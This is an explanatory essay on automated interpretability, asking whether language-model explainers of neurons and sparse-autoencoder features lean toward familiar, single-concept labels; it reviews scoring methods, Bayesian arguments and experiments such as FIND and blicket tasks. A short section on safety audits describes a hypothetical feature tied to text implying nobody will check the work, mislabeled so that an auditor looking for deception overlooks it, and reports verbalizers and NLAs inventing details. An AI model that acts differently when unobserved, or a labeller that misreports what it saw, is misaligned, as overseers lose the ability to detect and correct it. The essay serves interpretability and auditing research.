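# Do language models that explain neural networks narrow research toward familiar human concepts?

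## How language models propose explanations of a network's parts

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to or do. Researchers turned to it because a modern network has far more parts than people could inspect by hand. One concern is that a model trained on human text may favor concepts that are common in that text, regardless of the evidence. Research that relies on its explanations would then keep rediscovering things people already had names for.

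A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Before producing the next token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active on an input when its value is positive.

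Many neurons respond to more than one concept. The same neuron may be active on legal clauses and on baseball scores, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature is a pattern that some internal part of a network responds to or produces. The SAE takes a list of activations *h* and computes *z* = *f*(*Wh* + *b*), where *z* has many more entries than *h* but nearly all of them are zero. It then reconstructs *h* as *ĥ* = *Vz* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* until *ĥ* is close to *h* with only a few nonzero entries in *z*. Each entry of *z* gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *V* is that feature's direction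 in the space of activations. Researchers usually treat a neuron or one of these directions as representing a feature.

An SAE's features come without labels, so a person or a program has to work out what each one represents. An SAE built for a single layer of the model Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features.

### From excerpts to a sentence to a score

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and based each explanation on the 20 that activated the neuron most. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority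 of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than people. Just over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is perfect.

Others soon applied the method to SAE features instead of neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, made it cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries of features. Writing explanations for a million features cost about 200 dollars. Meng, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) still described the basic method as a prominent approach in *SAEVerbalizer*, while proposing a replacement.

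To illustrate the recipe, suppose no one yet knows what one direction in an SAE responds to. The direction is active on the word "now" when the word signals that a plan has changed, as in "the ferry now leaves at six" or "she will now miss the final", but stays at zero on "I am hungry now".

The researcher first runs a large body of text through the network and records where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. She then picks excerpts to show the explainer, the language model that proposes a hypothesis in words. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with marks around the active tokens and the strength of each activation.

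The explanation depends heavily on which excerpts she chooses. If she takes only the strongest activations, they may all come from ferry and train notices, and the explainer may propose "changes to transport timetables". If she draws evenly from strong and weak activations, it may propose something as broad as "the word 'now'". Paulo and colleagues found both problems in real features. The strongest excerpts led to specific explanations that didn't fit the feature's weaker activations, and an even spread sometimes led to explanations too broad to be useful. Both methods produce one-shot explanations, which the explainer writes once from a fixed set of examples, with no further experiments.

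A second model, the scorer, then tests the sentence by using it to predict where the feature is active in new text. The scorer may be the same model with a different prompt.

In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues devised, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, a feature's real activations on the six tokens of "The ferry now leaves from pier" might be 0, 0, 8, 2, 0, 0. A scorer given the explanation "the word 'now'" might predict 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, for a correlation of 0.97. If the test also includes the four tokens of "I am hungry now", where the feature stays at zero but the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0, 9, the same explanation scores only 0.62 over all ten tokens.

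In detection, the scorer reads a mixture of passages and says which of them activate the feature, rather than predicting numbers. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages for each feature, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strength, and 100 passages on which it was inactive. The explanation "changes to transport timetables" would lead a scorer to wrongly reject "the clinic now opens on Saturdays", and "the word 'now'" would lead it to wrongly accept "I am hungry now".

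In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature, such as "now" rather than "clinic". The loose label "the word 'now'" can score well on this test because it names the right token and the scorer only has to check the marks. It scores worse on detection, where the answer depends on the context. Paulo and colleagues suggest using both tests for this reason.

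They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so all three roughly approximate human judgement. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which is a large part of their appeal.

Some newer systems do not follow this pipeline. An interpretability agent such as MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, proposes its own test inputs, examines the resulting activations and uses them to plan further experiments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA needs no excerpts at explanation time, because one language model turns an activation directly into text and another rebuilds the activation from that text.

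### What the worry claims

In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf left it to future work to determine whether language models that write descriptions of a network's parts favor simple, self-contained concepts, such as names of cities, and miss abstract or relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement.

The idea that language models narrow research toward familiar human concepts involves three claims, any of which can be true when the others are false. The first is familiarity bias, meaning that an explainer proposes concepts that are common in text more readily than the evidence about the feature justifies. The second is that some features never get an accurate description. The third is homogenization, meaning that researchers as a group consider a less varied set of hypotheses because they all rely on the same few models.

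An explainer biased toward familiar concepts will still usually be right if most of the network's own features are familiar ones. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025) gives this possibility some support. It identified the neurons responsible for particular concepts, such as "cat", and found that their activation patterns aligned closely with human representations inferred from behaviour. The study started from concepts that have names, though, so the result has little bearing on features that have none.

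Explainers also miss features for reasons unrelated to bias. In the large Gemma SAE, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15 percent of a layer's features were never active in their 10 million tokens, so an explainer would have had no excerpts to read for them. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to about 1 percent, so the problem is partly the choice of text. Patterns that stretch over more than 32 tokens are hard to see in excerpts of that length. Some features make sense only through their effect on the output. A July 2024 write-up by the research group EleutherAI describes one that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could not find a pattern from the excerpts alone, but it did once the researchers also supplied the words that the feature made more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself".

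Researchers' ideas could become more alike even if every explanation were correct. The public site Neuronpedia hosts machine-written explanations of features, and visitors who look up the same feature find the same text. Researchers who all start from those texts might pursue the same few questions. Explainers could also make ideas more varied. Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the choice of model. Ten laboratories using different explainers could together consider more hypotheses than they would have without these tools, even if each explainer were biased. Measuring bias in one explainer therefore does not show how varied ideas are across a field.

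### Narrower than what?

"Narrow" is a comparison, and critics do not always say what they are comparing with.

Explanations in familiar terms may miss some of a network's real features. In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that humans and machines have differing concepts, and conclude that people will need new words for some of what networks represent. Bills and colleagues had already acknowledged that a neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word. If so, any explainer limited to short phrases in plain English will fail to capture part of what the network represents. But Hewitt and colleagues assume this difference in concepts, and Bills and colleagues raise it only as a possibility. It is hard to test because nobody has a list of the real features. An SAE's dictionary is an estimate of that list, and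 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that its coverage has unpredictable gaps. Existing labels can't be assumed correct either. Meng and colleagues graded their own system against Neuronpedia's explanations, and they acknowledge that agreement with these does not establish that an explanation is correct.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building an artificial part whose meaning they already know. Atkinson and Feucht report such a test of SASC, a method that summarizes the phrases a part responds to most. SASC recovered 88 percent of the known descriptions, and about 67 percent under harder conditions. This is a good result, but the testers built the artificial parts from short descriptions such as "contains sarcasm", so every right answer was something English could already express.

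A more modest baseline is what human researchers would have proposed. Language models compare somewhat favourably with much earlier work, which began with a list of concepts and looked for the parts that matched them. Meng and colleagues note that such a search depends on human hypotheses about what to look for. A language model can write any sentence, so it isn't limited to a fixed list. The harder comparison is with a person reading the same excerpts. People did better than GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 EleutherAI reported that explanations from language models were similar to human ones, but its human baseline was a single person who labelled 35 features, against 350 for the models. Even equal scores would not show whether the person and the model had the same idea. They would also be weak evidence of breadth, since people have favourite concepts too.

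The remaining baseline is a search that uses no words. SAE training is one example, since it takes only numbers as input. EleutherAI ran another, using a statistic called mutual information to find features whose activity depends on a token's position in the text. These made up less than 0.1 percent of the features in any layer. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) falls between verbal and wordless methods because it describes a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts. The weights can capture mixtures that a short phrase would oversimplify, but the method still relies on concepts that have names. A fully wordless search can find patterns that no phrase fits, though someone then has to interpret them.

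So the same explainer could be broader than a researcher with a checklist and much narrower than the network it describes.

### What depends on the name

Many people who label a network's parts do so to check what an AI system is doing. OpenAI said in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems and alignment problems, in which a system's aims differ from those its makers intended. An auditor with a million labelled features cannot read the excerpts behind each one, so she searches the labels.

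Suppose a feature is active when the text suggests that nobody will check the work. An explainer that sees 40 office emails might label it "workplace correspondence". That label fits the emails, but an auditor looking for signs of deception would skip the feature. Conversely, a feature that is active on any passage about lying could get the label "intent to deceive", and a model summarizing a detective novel would then appear to be planning to deceive someone.

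Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the GPT-4 explanations from Bills and colleagues and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the advice to treat machine-written labels only as hypotheses about a feature. Anthropic, which has used NLAs in safety audits of its Claude models, reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that they sometimes invent details that are not in the text. Anyone can catch these errors by rereading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is no transcript of the reasoning to compare it with.

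## Why an explainer's first guess leans toward common concepts

Several descriptions usually fit the excerpts an explainer reads, and a language model assigns higher probability to common phrases than to rare ones. If the excerpts don't single out one description, the explainer will probably choose a common phrase. This basic argument for familiarity bias fails when the excerpts are informative enough to single out one description and the explainer uses them well.

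Suppose a feature is active on "March", "June" and "October" in three excerpts, all from formal event announcements such as "the Society will hold its annual dinner on 4 March". The feature might respond to month names anywhere or only in such announcements, and all three excerpts fit both descriptions.

### How much evidence outweighs a prior

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a careful reasoner should favor one description over the other. She starts with each description's prior, the probability that it is correct before she reads any excerpts, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing those excerpts if the description were correct.

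Let the prior be 0.05 for "month names" and 0.0005 for "month names in formal event announcements", so that the broad description starts ahead by 100 to 1. Suppose also that half of all month names in the text occur in such announcements. If the feature responds to every month name, a randomly chosen excerpt has a probability of 0.5 of coming from an announcement. If the feature responds only in announcements, the probability is 1. After *n* excerpts, all from announcements, the odds in favor of the broad description are

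(0.05 / 0.0005) × 0.5ⁿ.

After three excerpts, the broad description still leads by 12.5 to 1. After seven, the narrow one is slightly ahead, and after ten it leads by about 10 to 1. With 40 excerpts, the number Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, it would lead by about 11 billion to 1. So with enough evidence, an ideal reasoner comes to favor the narrow description even though her prior favored the broad one.

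She needs more excerpts when the two descriptions are harder to tell apart. If 95 percent of month names occurred in announcements, the broad description would still be about 13 times as probable as the narrow one after 40 excerpts, and the narrow one would not become more probable until the ninetieth. A wrong choice would also matter less, because the descriptions would disagree about only one month name in twenty.

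A single month name in a private diary could show which description is false. It would be the narrow one if the feature were active on that name, and the broad one if the feature stayed at zero. But Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer only excerpts that activated the feature, so it never saw an inactive month name that would have ruled out the broad description.

### The pull of probable text

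Real explainers are not ideal reasoners, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave a reason to expect their priors to show. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. Finding the most probable output for a given input means maximizing P(output | input), and by Bayes' rule this is the same as maximizing

P(input | output) × P(output).

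When a task has only one right answer, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the right one is. In practice, a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible and the second factor helps determine which one it gives. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this multiplication, only that their errors should look as if they did.

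A modest misjudgment of the evidence can reverse the answer. Suppose an explainer behaves as if 80 percent of month names occurred in formal announcements, when only half do. After ten excerpts it would favor the broad description by about 11 to 1, although the correct odds are 10 to 1 for the narrow one.

To test for this effect, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks that follow a fixed rule, such as reversing the order of words or decoding a cipher by shifting each letter 13 places. They took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words of the altered sentences into nonsense. A program that applies the rule would do equally well on all three sets.

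GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of the words, its accuracy was 97 percent if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 percent if it was an improbable one. In one counting example, GPT-4 answered 30 for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29. Both numbers are easy to write, but 30 is much more common in text. Accuracy depended more on how common the answer was than on how common the input was. This is relevant to explainers because the explanation is their answer.

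Newer training methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. However, it did much better than its predecessors on unusual versions of familiar tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first.

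*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a review, treats the effect as established across a range of models and tasks, but its example is still GPT-4's score on ciphers. A search found no repeats of the experiments on models later than o1-preview, so the size of the effect in current models is unclear. Decoding a cipher is also quite different from explaining a feature. These experiments make it likely that an explainer leans toward probable phrases when it is uncertain, but they don't show how often it is uncertain or how many explanations are wrong as a result.

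### When the excerpts cannot decide

The month calculation assumed that the excerpts were a random sample, but many researchers use the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. Suppose the feature responds to all month names but responds most strongly in formal announcements. The ten strongest excerpts will then all be announcements, just as they would be if the feature responded only in announcements. A reasoner who knows how the excerpts were picked therefore learns nothing from them about which description is right, and her odds stay at 100 to 1. If she mistook them for a random sample, she would wrongly choose the narrow description.

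A poor choice of excerpts doesn't always favor the broader or more familiar idea. Paulo and colleagues describe two features for which the choice mattered in opposite ways. One was active on words such as "buffer". When shown the strongest excerpts, the explainer proposed the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When shown a sample of the whole range, it proposed an odd mixture of words for separation, "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The mixture was the better description, scoring 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the buffer concept.

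For the other feature, the strongest excerpts produced an explanation about food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample produced a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than guessing. Nobody could have told from the wording alone that the familiar concept was right for this feature but wrong for the buffer feature.

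Paulo and colleagues found that giving the explainer more excerpts raised scores only slightly, and that asking it to reason step by step did not significantly improve them. Perhaps the additional excerpts resembled the first ones and so didn't rule out any explanations. Or perhaps the explainer made poor use of them, as the argument for familiarity bias would predict. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

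Some features have too few excerpts to explain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 explanations that a language model acting as judge had scored at zero. In 18 percent of the cases, the feature was active less than 0.001 percent of the time, which left too few examples to characterize it. At that rate, 10 million tokens of text would contain fewer than 100 activations. In another 43.5 percent, the problem was the reference label, which a language model had written earlier from excerpts of the same kind. Because all 100 cases were apparent failures, the percentages are weak evidence about features in general. They also don't show whether the poor labels were too familiar or simply wrong.

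### Hypotheses that never get written down

An explainer usually writes one hypothesis and stops, instead of weighing every hypothesis against the evidence as an ideal reasoner would, so a good description may never be considered. If the explainer always returns its most probable answer, the second most probable one never appears. Random variation in the answers helps, but only if the researcher asks many times.

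Suppose an explainer proposes the correct description 2 percent of the time. The probability that it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for five attempts and about 87 percent for 100. At the rate Paulo and colleagues reported, 100 attempts at each of a million features would cost around 20,000 dollars. A scorer must then pick the right description out of the hundred, and it has its own biases.

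The prompt can narrow the range of answers further. Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the explainer to keep its interpretation concise and not to list several possibilities. They believe shorter explanations are generally more useful, and someone searching through a million labels would probably agree. But if an explainer gives one description a probability of 55 percent and another 40 percent, the reader sees only the first and can't tell that the second was almost as likely.

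An instruction to be brief also favors the broad description in the month example. The narrower description, "month names in formal event announcements", begins with the broad one, "month names", so the explainer can reach it only by continuing. Every added word lowers the probability of the whole phrase, and a request for brevity makes the explainer more likely to stop early. The prompt still allows some qualifications, since it includes a worked example in which three excerpts containing idioms lead to the label "common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

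The resulting labels can be hard to use. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for explaining language models, whose default prompt specifies labels that are short but discriminative. In the paper's demonstration, GPT-4.1-nano labelled concepts the software had extracted from a small model's activations on 100 news texts. Five of the first ten labels were "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A researcher could not tell from these labels whether or how the five concepts differ.

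News is full of names, so some of the repetition may be accurate. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that an uninterpretable concept can come from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to tell which. They also report that changing the prompt can instead make labels too specific to be useful.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, similarly warns that labels from a language model may carry over its biases, and that the wording of the instructions may limit which concepts it proposes. To avoid this, the study averaged numerical representations of the names of the objects that activated each concept. This removes the language model's wording preferences, but it still describes every concept in terms of objects that have names. The study did not measure the size of the language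 model's bias.

### Functions with hidden exceptions

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) set a task closer to an explainer's actual work. They built more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a neural network, so they knew the right description of each one. Some functions scored how closely a word was related to a hidden topic, such as road transport. Others followed a rule with an irregularity, such as returning a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Interpretability agents could run a function on inputs of their choice before describing it.

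The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It tended to find the general rule and miss small regions where the rule broke down. A bias toward familiar concepts would produce this result, since a list of countries and their capitals is a far more common idea than the same list without Asia. But an agent that never tries an Asian country has no evidence of the exception, whether or not it is biased. The instructions may also have contributed, because the published prompts call for "a good simple description" that explains most of the function's behavior, although the prompt for numerical functions includes a warning that part of the range may behave differently.

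The clearest sign of a preference for familiar concepts was the agents' choice of experiments. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". This worked for road transport, because "car" scored 0.98 and GPT-4 then tried buses, boats and helicopters until it had narrowed the topic to ground vehicles. It failed for topics such as arachnids or *The New York Times*, because every simple word scored close to zero and the agent had nothing to follow up.

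Schwettmann and colleagues then gave GPT-4 ten words to start from, two related to the hidden topic and eight unrelated. Its success rate on these functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89, even when it couldn't run its own experiments. GPT-4 could evidently name many of the less obvious topics once it had seen a relevant example, and its main difficulty was finding one.

The success rate overstates how precise the descriptions were. To score a description, a second model read it and chose which of three words it fitted, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The two wrong words came from other topics chosen at random. "Newspapers" would probably pass as a description of *The New York Times*, because the alternatives might be "skiing" and "GPU". An agent that replaced a narrow topic with a more common one could still score well. The results also date from 2023, and a stronger agent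 may choose its inputs better.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test of whether explainers favor common concepts would ask them to describe features, and would compare common and rare concepts under equally good evidence. *Embers of Autoregression* varied how common the answer was, but its tasks did not involve features. FIND asked for descriptions of functions, but it did not compare common and rare concepts in this way.

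Researchers could test for familiarity bias by building two artificial features, one that responds to the names of months and one that responds to the names of sailing knots. They would give the explainer the same number of equally clear excerpts for each, and make sure the correct descriptions were equally long. If the explainer did worse on knots, and its errors tended toward more common subjects such as boats, that would be good evidence of the bias. A search found no study of this kind.

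The closest available evidence is about verbalizers, language models that do the same job as the first half of an NLA. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a verbalizer's descriptions come from the activations or from what the verbalizer already knows. In one set of tests, the verbalizer received a model's activations on a text about a country such as the United States and had to name that country's currency.

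A verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 was right 64 percent of the time across six kinds of question. Llama 3.1 scored the same when given only the text, without activations. Ministral was right 68 percent of the time without activations and 61 percent with them. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that a verbalizer extracts any information about the other model beyond that model's input text.

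Li and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which the verbalizer knew facts that the other model did not. The verbalizer fabricated answers from its own knowledge, when a faithful description would have shown that the other model lacked the fact. Its prior knowledge overrode the evidence, as critics fear. But the experiment varied which model knew a fact, not how common a concept was. The claim that explainers favor common concepts more than the evidence justifies therefore has indirect support, from ciphers, artificial functions and factual questions.

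### When the common guess is the right one

A preference for common concepts can also make an explainer more accurate. Suppose 1,000 features respond to month names anywhere and 10 respond to them only in formal event announcements. An explainer reads three random excerpts that activate each feature. If half of the broad features' excerpts come from announcements, then about 125 of those features will have three announcements by chance, as will all 10 narrow ones. An explainer that answers "month names" for all 135 will be right 125 times, while one that always gives the narrower description will be right 10 times.

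An explainer's preference for common concepts helps when it matches the actual proportions of the network's features. But a language model's prior comes mostly from text, and how often people write about something is a poor guide to how many features a network has for it. People seldom write about commas, for example, but a network that has to predict the next token may need many features for punctuation. An explainer could underrate these features even where they are common.

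The proportions also seem to depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues found that 30 percent of the features in the large Gemma SAE were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10 percent in a smaller SAE of about 16,000 features for the same model. They suggest the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. If so, a preference for common concepts that suits a small dictionary will be too strong for a large one, and researchers have been building larger dictionaries.

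Even when an explainer's prior matches the proportions exactly, its errors can fall unevenly. In the example with 1,010 features, the explainer that always answers "month names" is wrong about all 10 narrow features, and those may be the ones an auditor is looking for. With ten random excerpts per feature, all 10 narrow features would show only announcements, but only about one of the 1,000 broad features would. For features whose excerpts are all announcements, the narrower description would therefore be right about ten times out of eleven, and an explainer with the same prior that used the evidence properly would choose it.

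## Features that combine several conditions

A compositional feature is one whose accurate description combines several conditions, such as "A and B but not C". Examples include the direction that is active on the word "now" only when a plan has changed, and a feature for month names in formal event announcements. If an explainer leaves out one of the conditions, the label still sounds right but includes cases where the feature is inactive.

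Polysemantic features respond to unrelated things, such as legal clauses and baseball scores. Two separate labels fully describe such a feature because either condition is enough to activate it. A compositional feature activates only when its conditions occur together, so giving each condition its own label produces two wrong labels. For example, a feature for month names in formal announcements stays at zero on a month name in a diary and on a formal announcement that mentions no month.

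### How many combinations there are

A set of 1,000 basic concepts contains 499,500 different pairs. "A and B" and "A or B" each give 499,500 candidate descriptions, and "A and not B" gives 999,000 because the order matters. That makes 1,998,000 descriptions that use two concepts, compared with 1,000 that use one. Adding a third concept takes the number into the billions.

Even a reasoner who doesn't favor familiar ideas therefore has reason to start with single concepts. If she gives half of her prior to single concepts and half to pairs, and divides each half evenly, each single concept starts out about 2,000 times as likely as each pair. In the month example, each excerpt from an announcement doubled the odds in favor of the narrower description. At that rate, she would need 11 excerpts to overcome the gap.

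A search this large also turns up false matches. Suppose the researcher checks every pair against 20 excerpts, and a wrong description has a 50% chance of being right about each one. It would be right about all 20 roughly one time in a million, so about two of the two million pairs would fit perfectly by luck. So a preference for single concepts is a familiarity bias only if it persists despite enough evidence to justify choosing a pair.

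### Searching through formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020) showed in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* that researchers can search for combinations without a language model. Earlier work had matched each neuron with the single closest concept on a list. Mu and Andreas instead searched for logical formulas built from the listed concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

Their main test used a network that recognizes scenes in photographs. People had already marked which parts of each test image showed water, a bed, the color blue and so on, for 1,105 concepts in all. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active at the 0.5 percent of image positions where it responded most strongly. They then scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU):

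IoU = (positions where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (positions where at least one of these holds).

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 positions, "water" is true at 140, and 40 positions belong to both groups. The IoU is 40/200, or 0.20. Adding "and not blue" removes 80 of the water positions, only five of which activated the neuron. The overlap falls to 35, but the IoU rises to 35/125, or 0.28, because the number of positions where the formula is true but the neuron is inactive falls from 100 to 25.

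Nobody can test every long formula, so the search kept only the ten best formulas at each step and tried extending each with every concept on the list, which gave roughly 33,000 candidates per step. As a result, the search may miss a good pair of concepts if both match poorly on their own.

The single concept that best matched one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and other places to play but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. Across all neurons, the average IoU rose 68 percent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, but the match is still poor. Some of the increase may come from flexibility alone, because a longer formula can always fit the data used in the search at least as well as a shorter one.

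Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged that 31 percent were polysemantic and that the other 88 had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the concepts in the formula were obviously related, as with types of tower. Another 28 combined concepts with no obvious relation. For example, the images for "cradle or bus or fire escape" shared vertical rails, which nobody had labeled. The last ten had the form "A and not B", such as water or rivers that are not blue.

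For many of the 88 neurons, the formula was long because the list lacked the right entry. A language model able to look at the images might do better than the formula search on these neurons, because it could write short, ordinary phrases such as "sports fields" or "vertical rails". It would be more likely to go wrong on the ten "A and not B" neurons, about 8 percent of the sample, where a label such as "water" seems plausible but is false.

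The same method found combinations of more practical importance in a small network that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron was active mainly when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network toward answering "contradiction". This crude shortcut fails whenever the second sentence refers to the same man in other words. A short label such as "men" would hide the shortcut because it omits the condition that the word is missing from the second sentence.

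In this network, the better a formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas suggest that simple rules about words are too crude for judging how two sentences relate, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably responding to a spurious pattern.

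### Whether language models avoid "and"

A formula search tries "and" as readily as "or", but a language model may not. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task from developmental psychology in which some objects, called blickets, can switch on a machine. Any one blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all of them at once. The models played a text version with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. They could add or remove one object at a time for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets.

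The models did worse under "and" rules than under "or" rules, across model families and prompt styles. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that "and" rules are not inherently harder, because a program that always made the most informative move solved both kinds every time. With eight objects, the program averaged 12.7 steps for "and" rules and 14.6 for "or" rules.

But that program explored almost perfectly, unlike the models. A program that moved objects at random eliminated 94 percent of the wrong hypotheses under "or" rules and 88 percent under "and" rules. Random moves don't favor either kind of rule, so part of the gap between the models' scores on the two kinds probably comes from the task itself.

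Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. If an object switches on the machine by itself, one test shows that it is a blicket and needs no partner. If two objects switch the machine on together, either might have been enough alone, so further tests are necessary.

A version in which the models didn't have to explore provides better evidence of bias. GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the observations that the near-perfect program had collected, which left only one possible answer. Scores under "and" rules improved, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to perfect. GPT-4o still did worse on "and" than on "or". In one transcript, GPT-4o wrote that one object had switched on the machine by itself, which had never happened, and concluded that its partner was not a blicket.

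The comparison with people used an experiment that psychologists had already run on adults and four-year-olds. Participants first saw evidence that a machine followed an "and" rule, then saw new objects placed on the same machine. Objects A and B each did nothing alone, but A and C together switched it on. This could mean that C is enough by itself or that the machine needs both. The four-year-olds used what they had learned about the machine and tended to count A as a blicket. Adults were more inclined to assume an "or" rule despite the earlier evidence, and most of the models resembled the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models learned this tendency from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

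Their remedy changes the prior. The model proposes many hypotheses, and the procedure discards duplicates and gives each remaining hypothesis equal weight. The model then chooses actions that will eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, updates the list and repeats. If a model proposes the same "or" rule in 18 of 20 attempts and a different "and" rule in each of the other two, all three rules get equal weight. The gap between "and" and "or" disappeared when the procedure started with enough distinct hypotheses. The method still can't recover a rule that the model never proposes.

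Newer models vary a great deal. Samiei and colleagues ran a similar task with four objects and counted how often participants identified both the objects and the rule. With "and" rules, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials, a higher rate than human adults (34 of 51), while DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in only 8 of 24. With "or" rules, both models succeeded in all 24 trials, and 48 of 51 adults succeeded. The 24 trials covered only six arrangements, each repeated four times, so small differences between models mean little. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark on which smaller models improve with size but still fall far short of revising their hypotheses flexibly.

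No model had to explain a feature in these experiments, but an explainer that reads only activating excerpts faces the same ambiguity as someone who has seen A and C only together on the machine. An explainer biased toward "or" rules would drop a condition when describing the feature for month names in formal announcements.

Adults also did worse when they could not choose the evidence. Under "and" rules, those who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69 percent of the time, while those who watched a recording of someone else's tests did so 45 percent of the time. Samiei and colleagues found that language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, so letting an explainer do so may not be enough to fix the problem.

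### Giving one feature several labels

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that gives a feature five labels instead of one. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top one percent of the feature's activations, converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the excerpts into five groups by meaning. An explainer then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and labels the group.

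A language model writes ten new texts that fit a label, and the label's score, called AUC, is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. A useless label therefore scores about 0.5. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels for each neuron scored 0.85 on average, while the single GPT-4 explanations from Bills and colleagues scored 0.64.

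This comparison favors PRISM, which gets five attempts while the older method gets one. The average over all five labels was 0.65, about the same as the older method. Each label has its own test texts, so if a feature responded to five different things, five correct labels would all score well. The low average suggests that many of the labels were weak. Using more groups raised the best label's score but lowered the average, which Kopf and colleagues attribute to splitting patterns that belong together.

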